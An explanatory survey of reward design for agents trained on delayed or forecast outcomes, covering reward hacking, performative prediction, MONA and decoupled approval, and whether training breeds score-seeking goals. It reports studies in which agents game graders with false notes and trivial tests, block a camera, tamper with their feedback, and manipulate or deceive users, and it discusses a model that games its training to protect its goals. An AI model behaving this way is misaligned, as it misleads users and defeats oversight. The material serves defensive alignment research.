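In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model. Distance is also a poor measure of harm. Raising only the probability of a false note, from 1% to 50%, gives a KL divergence of about 1.6. Picking the best of 16 plans without deception gives 1.8, so a limit that allows that improvement also allows the false notes.

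### Held-out and refreshed predictors

The developer can train a second forecaster on data from different customers and never use it as a reward. If the first forecaster's scores keep rising while the second's stay flat, the agent is probably exploiting the first. Ye and Benton used their expert this way, and in some experiments it graded about 100 new samples every 50 steps. Such checks show the developer when to stop training, but they don't improve the reward. The second forecaster also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose among versions of the agent, because this partly selects for versions that benefit from its errors.

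Refitting the predictor to the agent's new behaviour improves the reward. In Han, Hu and Liu's experiment, it made the difference between 57.5% and 0.5%. Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader every few hundred steps on the expert's written assessments of new work. With Haiku 4.5, this matched training directly on the expert's scores and used a tenth as many expert assessments. Rewriting the grader's instructions instead of fine-tuning it brought little benefit after the first round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

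Refitting on late outcomes has two drawbacks. Renewals that arrive on day 120 reflect the agent's behavior on day 30, so the predictor is always 90 updates behind. A renewal also records only whether the customer stayed, not why. When Ye and Benton trained a grader only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps of every refit. Written assessments alone worked as well as assessments with scores, so a developer should probably also record why customers left.

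Developers can also refit the predictor to resist known tricks without waiting for outcomes. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge with 20,000 extra examples, each an answer cut to its first sentence and marked wrong. The new judge accepted almost none of the empty answers, including ones absent from its training data. A developer could similarly add false closing notes to old logs from customers who left.

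### Following a sample to resolution

The most direct defence is to leave a random group of customers with one fixed version of the agent until their contracts come up for renewal. This also tests the outcome predictor.

Meng and colleagues give a formula for combining such checks with predictions. If the prediction is $\hat{y}$, the real result is $y$, and the developer checks each case with probability $q$, the corrected value is

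$$\hat{y} + \frac{S}{q}(y - \hat{y})$$

where $S$ is 1 for a checked case and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the true result, however poor the predictor, as long as the developer fixes the prediction before seeing the outcome. Suppose the forecaster predicts 87% for 1,000 customers and the developer follows 200 of them. If only 73% of those renew, the 14-point gap is more than four times its standard error. Individual corrections are too noisy to make good rewards. With $q = 0.2$, a customer predicted at 0.87 who leaves gets a corrected value of about −3.5.

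Choosing which cases to check can help training more than checking at random. Mao and colleagues checked a quarter of their agent's groups of attempts against the real benchmark. The agent's success rate reached 53.5% when they picked the groups at random and 61.0% when they picked the groups whose advantages a check was likely to change most. Checking a group changes nothing if the simulator predicts success for all eight attempts and all eight really failed, because the advantages are zero either way. But a deliberately chosen sample doesn't show how wrong the predictor is overall, so the developer still needs some random checks.

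### Early warnings

The earliest check happens before training. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 samples from the starting policy were enough to identify every pattern that could win. The developer of the accounts agent could have it write a few thousand practice logs, count each kind of note that the log doesn't support, and measure how much that kind raises the forecast.

The most useful measurement during training may be whether the predictor and an expert agree about which attempts at the same task are better. Ye and Benton measured this by correlating the advantages each would assign to the attempts and averaging the correlation across tasks. The correlation fell as the policy trained, and fell faster with graders that were easier to exploit. The accounts agent could draft several replies to the same email without sending them, so this check doesn't need renewal data. But it takes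 about a thousand graded samples, and in some of Ye and Benton's runs the expert's scores fell while the correlation was still positive.

Developers can catch cruder exploits with simpler measurements. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. A false closing note would cause neither change, but a general honesty test might detect it. When Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on ratings given before the outcome, the assistants also did worse than the original model on standard tests of truthfulness. Developers can run such tests on every new version the same day.

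## How agents influence the outcomes and people they are scored on

An agent can learn something the developer doesn't want even from an accurate reward. Suppose the accounts agent stops mentioning that customers can take their data with them when they leave, and some renew because they fear losing it. Those renewals are real, so a developer who waited a year to count them would find no error in the reward, but training on them would teach the agent to keep withholding the information.

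### When training rewards influence

The accounts agent can raise its rewards by influencing a person, the predictor or a later day's work:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{action} &\to \text{customer's beliefs} \to \text{renewal} \to \text{reward}\\
\text{action} &\to \text{company records} \to \text{refitted predictor} \to \text{later rewards}\\
\text{action} &\to \text{tomorrow's queue} \to \text{tomorrow's reward}
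\end{aligned}$$

In a causal diagram, each arrow means that one thing affects another. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses such diagrams to apply a test from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Under this test, an agent has an incentive to control something if arrows lead from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward credited to that action.

Training on renewals rewards an agent for changing a customer's beliefs in any way that leads to a renewal, whether it explains the product or misleads the customer. If the reward comes from a model that predicts renewals, the agent could influence that model by persuading customers who were going to renew anyway to set up a new feature. After the next refit, the model would overestimate how much the feature increases renewals and give higher rewards for every later setup. The agent could also change which customers it serves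 the next day by sending dissatisfied ones to another department.

If each day is a separate rollout and the developer updates the agent only on that day's reward, later rewards don't count toward today's action. They do count if a single rollout covers several days, or if the developer compares versions of the agent over months and keeps the most successful one. A longer incentivized episode includes more of the real outcome, but also more of the ways the agent can influence the outcomes and people it is scored on.

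### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can influence an outcome just by publishing a forecast. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the chance of the predicted event. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect invalidated economic forecasts, because an authoritative forecast changes the activity it describes. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general mathematical framework for performative predictions in 2020.

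Suppose account managers see a forecast of each customer's chance of renewing and neglect customers who seem likely to leave. If the forecast is $p$, the true chance is $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$. The developer rewards the forecaster for a low Brier score.

| Forecast | True chance of renewal | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 55% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

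Only the 40% forecast is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call it *performatively stable*, because no other forecast would score better against the outcomes that the 40% forecast produces. The 0% forecast is *performatively optimal*, because it scores best when each forecast is judged against the outcomes it produces itself. It is wrong by 20 points and halves the customer's chance of renewing, but it also makes the outcome less uncertain. That uncertainty adds 0.16 to the score instead of 0.24, and the forecast's error adds 0.04, for a total of 0.20, where lower is better.

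Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, honest forecasts are guaranteed the best expected score only if the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that without this assumption, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only accurate forecast doesn't score best. If the event's probability is a random smooth function of the forecast, then under mild conditions there is almost surely no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% that is both accurate and optimal.

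They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For the Brier score with two outcomes, their bound comes to

$$|p - f(p)| \le L\,\bigl|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr|$$

where $L$ is the most that the true chance can move per point of forecast. In the example the limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 points, and the actual error is 20. With two outcomes, a developer who knows $L$ can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But any such rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

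An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad outcome if people act on it. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would then match it. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so rewarding accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run much less likely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a developer can always find forecasts that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity, but warns that such forecasts aren't always desirable.

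One remedy is to treat the outcome as fixed when updating the forecast. In the renewals example, a forecast of 0% leads to a renewal rate of 20%, so the developer trains the forecaster toward 20%. That forecast leads to 30%, the next to 35%, and the forecasts approach 40%. Ordinary supervised training on observed outcomes works this way. Reinforcement learning on the score doesn't, because it gives a forecast credit for moving the outcome. The remedy makes forecasts honest, but when several forecasts would be accurate, the starting forecast determines which one training reaches. In the bank example, repeated training leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it.

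*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. A developer could also hide the forecasts from the account managers and use them only as rewards. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by training on events that had already resolved, but they didn't test a forecaster whose published forecasts affect its later training data.

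### Incentives that a training method can reveal

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which the developer optimizes a model and deploying it changes the data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner begins to exploit such changes. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. But a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can also improve its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

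They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. To test this, they had an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at once but costs 1 on the next move. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should ignore that cost and defect. A simple policy-gradient method did so almost every time, but other training set-ups brought out cooperation:

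- *Population-based training* runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. It often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and frequent replacement.
- A second policy gradient, which adjusted the first to maximise total reward over several moves, also produced cooperation. It did so only when it counted more than one move.
- Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, with no outer loop at all. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which earns −0.5. It can therefore miss the immediate advantage of defecting.

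A developer could set up population-based training without calling it that. Suppose ten versions of the accounts agent each handle their own customers, and every month the developer replaces the worst two with copies of the best two. Even if each version learns only from same-day rewards, the monthly selection favours versions whose earlier work made their current customers easier to satisfy.

Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. In most settings, this brought cooperation close to its level without selection, but it was still as high as 20% with ten learners and selection after every move. In a simulated news service, population-based training improved click predictions faster but also changed readers' interests faster and further, and rotating the learners didn't help. The simulation assumed that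 articles change readers' interests, so the experiment shows only that the training method can amplify the effect.

### Training on users' approval

Users' ratings arrive quickly, but the agent can influence the people who give them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

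| Setting | Why harmful answers earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users wanted support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking travel | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Users who tried it had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Users liked agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

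The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions, whatever the exact cue, and encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

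Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mixture. This helped only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried more subtly to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user ratings, so they would not have revealed the problem.

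The experiments involved no real users. In the advice setting, the researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume users generally have a good experience after a harmful action, but their argument depends on only a small minority reacting this way. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training.

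*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, a more recent paper by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, uses a simulation to compare agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term well-being. The engagement agents gave users immediate comfort but didn't make them less lonely. The simulation assumes that repeated comfort does cumulative harm, so it shows what training would do if that were true of people.

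### MONA: no credit from later steps

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes the paths that run through later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reward each action with

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training then treats each step as if it were a whole rollout, which is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

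Suppose the accounts agent could ask customers to send complaints to an address that the company doesn't log, which would add 0.5 to the evening's score. The overseer sees no use in this and rates it 0, but rates answering a customer's question 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit redirecting the complaints with 0.5 and reinforce it. MONA would credit it with 0 and reinforce answering the question. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they see no reason to approve of it.

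Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, immediate reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step, so it could earn reward by writing a false closing note. MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get undeserved reward.

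They tested MONA in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards at each step and changing only whether earlier steps got credit for later ones:

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote trivial tests and code that passed only those | Lower measured reward, but better code on independent tests |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | Hid the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
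| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA removed the benefit of writing easy tests, because the test-writing step received no credit for the program's score. MONA would not have stopped the agent from copying the expected answers into the program, because that takes only one step.

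In the loan task, nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored roughly that, and the ordinary agent scored higher. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, only the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, but this probably wasn't why the ordinary agent hid it, because the agent still used tone instead of stating the nationality when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty.

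In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reproduced the simpler, tabular version of the camera experiment. For the neural-network version, Heath checked the released results without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task properly in 7.7%. The MONA agent did the task properly in 99.9% of cases and never exploited the camera.

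### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that experts first took for a mistake. MONA would find the best policy if the overseer's estimates were perfect, and one at least as good as an expert's if the estimates equalled the true value of continuing as that expert would. Real estimates can fail to meet either condition. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because the risks it addresses were still limited.

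Imperfect estimates from the overseer can still be useful. With random noise added to the estimates in the camera task, the agent needed credit from a few later steps to do well. Even when the noise was large, the agent did the task at some horizon without exploiting the camera. Longer horizons made the exploit more likely.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best version never exploited the camera but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results came from a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

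More accurate forecasts can also make MONA less safe. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval. The agent went back to signaling nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to it. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer should therefore base approval on understanding why a plan would help, without seeing its actual consequences.

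This rules out several of the rewards that developers use for delayed outcomes. A predictor based on customers' behaviour 30 days later rewards whatever changed that behaviour, including deception. When raters see simulated consequences, as they did in Liang and colleagues' work on shopping assistants, they catch some false claims but can also reward plans they don't understand. Under MONA, an experienced manager, or a model trained to imitate one, would instead judge each of the accounts agent's messages from what was known when the agent sent it. The developer could then update the agent the same day.

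### Decoupled approval

Approving each action separately still leaves the agent a reason to tamper with the approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by sampling two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, $a$, and the overseer evaluates the other, $k$. Training changes only the probability of $k$.

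Suppose carrying out $a$ adds an undeserved amount $c$ to whatever score the overseer gives. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest score, the average update is

$$E\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] = E\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr]$$

The $c$ term averages to zero because, like a baseline, it doesn't depend on $k$. An action that tampers therefore gets no extra credit for doing so.

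Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The agents received feedback through the positions of blocks, which they could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
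| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with immediate approval, which removed the incentive to set up later tampering. Agents trained with immediate approval still moved the blocks when they came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The agent trained against a tampering detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which often escaped detection.

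The accounts agent could draft two replies to an email and send one, and the overseer could grade the other. A developer could do the same with a performative forecaster, whose forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. The developer would publish one forecast and grade another, so that no forecast gets credit for the change it causes.

The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts every score by the same amount. If a cheerful customer puts the overseer in a generous mood, all the scores rise equally and the effect cancels out. But if the agent's messages convince the overseer that discounts keep customers, drafts that offer discounts score higher and training favours them. The theory also assumes that the overseer knows the task well enough to approve the actions that are best in the long run. In the apple experiments, that knowledge came from a network trained on the true rewards. The accounts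 agent's overseer would have to judge which messages will help keep customers a year later.

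## Whether training on forecasts teaches concern for consequences or for the score

A developer who bases the accounts agent's reward on forecasts hopes to get an agent that works to keep customers. But training only reinforces behaviour that earned good forecasts, and several goals could produce that behaviour.

### Four hypotheses

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats a model as motivated by X if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X. This definition describes the model's behaviour without specifying what happens inside the network.

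Suppose an experienced account manager reads the agent's log every evening and forecasts each customer's chance of renewing. Let $Y$ be 1 if the customer renews next March and 0 if not, $\hat{Y}$ the manager's forecast, and $S$ an early sign of success, such as a closed complaint. An agent with the goal $X$ chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a E[X \mid a]$$

where the expectation reflects the agent's own beliefs. Training on the forecasts could produce any of these:

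- *The outcome*: $X = Y$. The agent values the renewal itself.
- *The score*: $X = \hat{Y}$. The agent values a high forecast. If a critic or a predictor replaces the manager, it values a high prediction.
- *Early signs*: $X = S$. The agent values closed complaints, even if closing one helps neither the renewal nor the forecast.
- *Habits*: there is no $X$. The agent has learned responses to particular kinds of situation, such as refunding a double charge, because they scored well.

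In many situations all four lead to the same choice. Suppose a customer complains about a double charge:

| Action | Chance of renewal | Forecast | Chance that the complaint closes today | Average past score of this response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the charge and explain the mistake | 85% | 87% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Send a form apology | 70% | 73% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Pass the customer to another department | 65% | 66% | 10% | 0.66 |

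The forecasts are slightly too high, but this doesn't affect the choice. An agent that values renewals and one that values forecasts will choose the same action whenever that action ranks first in both columns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model that pursues a grader's judgment behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

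Other situations separate them:

| Situation | Values renewals | Values the forecast | Values closed complaints | Has only habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false closing note would raise the forecast | Leaves it out | Writes it | Leaves it out | Writes it if such notes scored well in training |
| Repairing a hidden fault would prevent cancellations in the autumn but leave three complaints open tonight | Repairs the fault | Closes the complaints | Closes the complaints | Closes the complaints |
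| A new manager gives higher forecasts for long emails, without good reason | Changes nothing | Writes longer emails | Changes nothing | Changes nothing until training does |
| Nobody will score today's work | Works for renewals | Has no score to raise, unless it suspects that someone is scoring it after all | Closes complaints | Works as usual |

A single choice can still mislead us about an agent's motive, because an agent that values renewals and understands its training might write the false note to score well and so stop training from changing its goal. Real agents may also combine these motives, for example by following habits with routine complaints and thinking about renewal only in unusual cases.

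Whether an agent cares about consequences or about its score matters most after training, when its work may go unchecked. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

### Carlsmith's two cases

Carlsmith compares two ways of training a model for distant results. One uses long episodes and rewards the model for real consequences, while the other uses short episodes and rewards it for seeming to serve the long-term result.

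With month-long episodes, training penalises a model for ignoring anything that affects its reward within the month. It applies no direct pressure to care about later events, and it penalises a model that gives up reward this month for something next year. The same argument holds for five-minute episodes. Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes make a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal about consequences after the incentivized episode, somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that the model practises reasoning about distant consequences, which would also serve a longer-term goal. He also has an intuition that a model trained to look a year ahead is more likely to drop the time limit altogether, but says he doesn't know how to justify it.

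The developer who waits for renewals is using long episodes. An agent that values only this year's renewals then has a within-episode goal, while one that also values renewals over the next ten years has a beyond-episode goal.

The developer who trains on the manager's forecasts is using short episodes, and the agent's reward never depends on the renewals. If the agent comes to value them, it has acquired a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith remarks that one can view this approach as deliberately trying to create *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model learns a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. For example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. Developers usually regard goal misgeneralization as a failure, but this developer rewards high forecasts and hopes that the agent will learn to value the renewals instead.

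The span of the manager's forecast, not the length of the episode, limits how far ahead such an agent learns to plan. If the manager forecasts three years of revenue, training encourages plans that look good over three years, even though the update happens the day after the forecast.

### Why a goal might outlast the episode

Carlsmith argues that one reason to expect some beyond-episode goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve the mathematics problem it is given may still have the goal of getting it solved after its five-minute episode ends. The goal of keeping a customer has no built-in time limit either.

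Models may also measure time differently than developers do. The accounts agent might learn that it has 200 messages to settle a complaint, but a customer can take two weeks to answer one of them. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a limit on messages doesn't confine a goal to any span of calendar time.

However, training penalises long-term goals whenever pursuing them reduces reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, and earns no reward. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately, and Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, the model might choose the short-term reward only to protect its long-term goal.

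This remedy works against a developer who trains on forecasts, because the developer wants the agent to have the beyond-episode goal. Suppose repairing the hidden fault raises the true chance of renewal from 80% to 86%, but the manager, who can't see the fault, lowers the forecast from 80% to 77%. Training then discourages the repair. Every mistake that changes which action gets the best forecast slightly trains the agent to ignore the renewal.

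### What noisy assessments leave open

An agent that learns to value something beyond the episode may still not value what the developer intended. Carlsmith argues that an assessment of long-run effects is probably "noisier" than a reward that depends on those effects, which makes it harder to distinguish between long-term goals. In his example, a developer can see that a model's behaviour will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm outsiders. Observing those three years before assigning the reward would show whether it did.

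The accounts agent could value satisfied customers, customers who can't easily leave, or many signed contracts. On an ordinary day, each goal might lead it to answer quickly and offer a sensible discount. The manager would give a similar forecast whichever goal the agent had, so training wouldn't favor satisfied customers over the other two.

Waiting for the real outcome only partly solves this problem, since an agent that hides customers' right to take their data elsewhere also gets real renewals. Carlsmith's argument therefore holds only if the later reward measures the harm and comes after the harm has become visible.

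### Where the renewals fall under each method

Applying Carlsmith's definition means asking how late a consequence can be and still affect the reward for the action that caused it:

| Method | Latest consequence that can affect the action's reward | A goal of getting this year's renewals is |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rollouts | The renewal | Within the episode |
| Rewards added later | The renewal | Within the episode |
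| Hindsight credit | The renewal, if the credit model links it to the action | Within the episode |
| Critic as a baseline only | The renewal | Within the episode |
| Bootstrapping at the end of the day | The customer's situation that evening | Beyond the episode |
| Outcome predicted from 30-day signals | The customer's behaviour over 30 days | Beyond the episode |
| Same-day milestones | The complaint closing | Beyond the episode |
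| MONA | What the overseer can see of that step | Beyond the episode |

Moving the renewals inside the episode brings the score closer to the outcome, but the two can still differ because the reward then comes from a record in the company's database. An agent that pursues the score rather than the renewal itself would edit the record as readily as it would get the customer to sign.

An agent can show foresight about renewals even if its reward never depends on them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, with MONA, more of that foresight comes from the overseer's approval and less from optimization.

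### Bootstrapping and the limits of the definition

Bootstrapping is the hardest case for this definition. OpenAI Five trained on 34-second segments, so the result of a game could affect how the agent played its opening moves only through the critic, and only in later games.

How long, then, is the incentivized episode for an opening move? Carlsmith refers both to what training punishes and to what the updates causally depend on, which leaves room for at least three answers:

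- If the update to the opening move itself has to depend on the consequence, the episode lasts at most 34 seconds.
- If it is enough that training punishes a policy that neglects the consequence, the episode covers most or all of the game. A policy that opens carelessly keeps reaching positions from which it has usually lost, and the critic learns to rate those positions poorly.
- If any later update may depend on the consequence, the episode can extend past the end of the game, because the result changes the critic for every game that follows.

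The last answer is too broad because it would include a customer's angry letter that persuades the developer to redesign the reward, even though no action gets credit or blame for the letter. The first is too narrow because it makes OpenAI Five's long-range skill look like an accident. Carlsmith acknowledges that defining the episode precisely "might get tricky" and invites others to try.

A more useful test is whether training would eventually correct the policy if its behaviour began to affect the late result differently. Suppose $20 credits start driving customers away after eleven months. If the developer refits the critic on each year's renewals, the critic's predictions for customers with credits will fall, and training will start to discourage credits. If the developer freezes the critic, training will keep encouraging them. The update on 3 March may be identical in both cases, but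 the renewals affect what the agent learns only if the developer refits the critic.

By this test, refitting pushes the policy to produce renewals, but after a year's delay. It doesn't follow that the agent values them. A policy can learn which situations tend to end well without representing how they end. Even the decoders that predicted attacks from OpenAI Five's memory didn't show what its goals were.

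Bootstrapping also creates a narrower version of the score hypothesis. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes an agent that seeks the reward for the whole episode from one that seeks only the return credited to its current action. With one final reward and no discounting, every action has the same return, so the two agents behave identically. A critic's prediction can make them behave differently. In the earlier example, the critic's prediction made a $20 credit look profitable, although it lost money on average. An agent that seeks the return on its current action gives the credit, while one that values the money from renewals and knows how customers react does not.

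### The case for score-seeking

The strongest reason to expect an agent to value the score is that training selects for whatever raises it. A model that understands its situation well will get at least as much reward by choosing the actions it expects to score well as by trying to do the task, and it will get more wherever the forecaster is wrong. Agents that fit the other three hypotheses would miss some of that reward.

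Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a way to calculate how much this matters. They show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, also describes how reinforcement learning changes traits that the reward doesn't target. In their experiments with GRPO, its estimates closely tracked the real changes. In the simplest case, where each kind of rollout becomes more common in proportion to its reward $r$, the average level of a trait $z$ changes with each update by

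$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)}{\bar{r}}$$

Let the trait be reasoning about how to please the manager, and suppose it occurs in 1% of rollouts, each covering one customer. Ordinary rollouts earn an average forecast of 0.80. For some customers, the reasoning finds a trick that adds an undeserved 0.10:

| Customers for whom a trick works | Average score with the reasoning | Share of rollouts with it after 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
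|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.802 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.820 | 11% | Nearly 100% |

GRPO rescales rewards, so the speed would differ in practice. The trait can become more common even if it doesn't cause the higher scores. If the agent thinks about the manager mainly when it is working slowly and carefully, rewarding careful work will also make thoughts about the manager more common.

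Score-seeking also transfers well between tasks. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in both customer service and programming, while a habit of refunding double charges is useless in programming. *The behavioral selection model* argues that when a training task is unfamiliar and the model can identify what would score well, training strengthens its general motives more than its specialised ones. *Physics of RL* (2026) finds the same tendency in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in the training tasks makes reasoning about reward dominant even if it is rare at first. An agent that trains only on customer accounts should therefore be less prone to score-seeking than a general-purpose model.

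### Reward as reinforcement

The best-known objection comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, whom Højmark and colleagues cite for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, but the agent doesn't necessarily want it.

Suppose the accounts agent reasons that a customer has paid twice and should be refunded. It issues the refund, and the manager gives a high forecast. The update strengthens the agent's tendency to refund double charges. It doesn't add a thought about forecasts, because no such thought helped produce the action. To become a score-seeker this way, the agent would already have to be acting partly on thoughts about the score.

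The objection also holds that the argument from selection would support conclusions it shouldn't. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't treat that as their main goal. And if high forecasts always accompany closed complaints in training, selecting for high forecasts selects just as strongly for closing complaints. Which goal the network learns must then depend on something else, such as which is easier to learn or which it had to begin with.

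This argument was more persuasive for agents like OpenAI Five, which started with random weights and so had no concept of a critic. A language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its first rollout, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about them. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default.

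Turner's distinction also changes how to interpret exploits of flawed predictors. Zhao and colleagues found a policy that answered every question with an opener such as "Solution", but it may never have represented its judge. To learn this, it only had to produce the word a few times and be rewarded. An agent seeks the score in Turner's sense only if it would reliably choose a high score with the task unfinished over completing the task without that score.

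### Why an accurate score gives no edge

In the table of tricks, the reasoning gained nothing when there were no errors to exploit. Carlsmith makes the same point with an analogy. If a supervisor is hard to manipulate and good at judging whether today's work will lead to long-term profit, an employee who aims at long-term profit will do at least as well in reviews as one who aims at the reviews, because the first wastes no time thinking about the supervisor.

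The argument is sound, but it assumes that the forecast ranks actions correctly in every situation the agent can bring about. The forecasters and judges in earlier experiments fell well short of this, especially once a policy had trained against them. The argument also shows only that training would be neutral between the two goals or slightly favour the outcome, so an agent that began by seeking the score could continue to do so.

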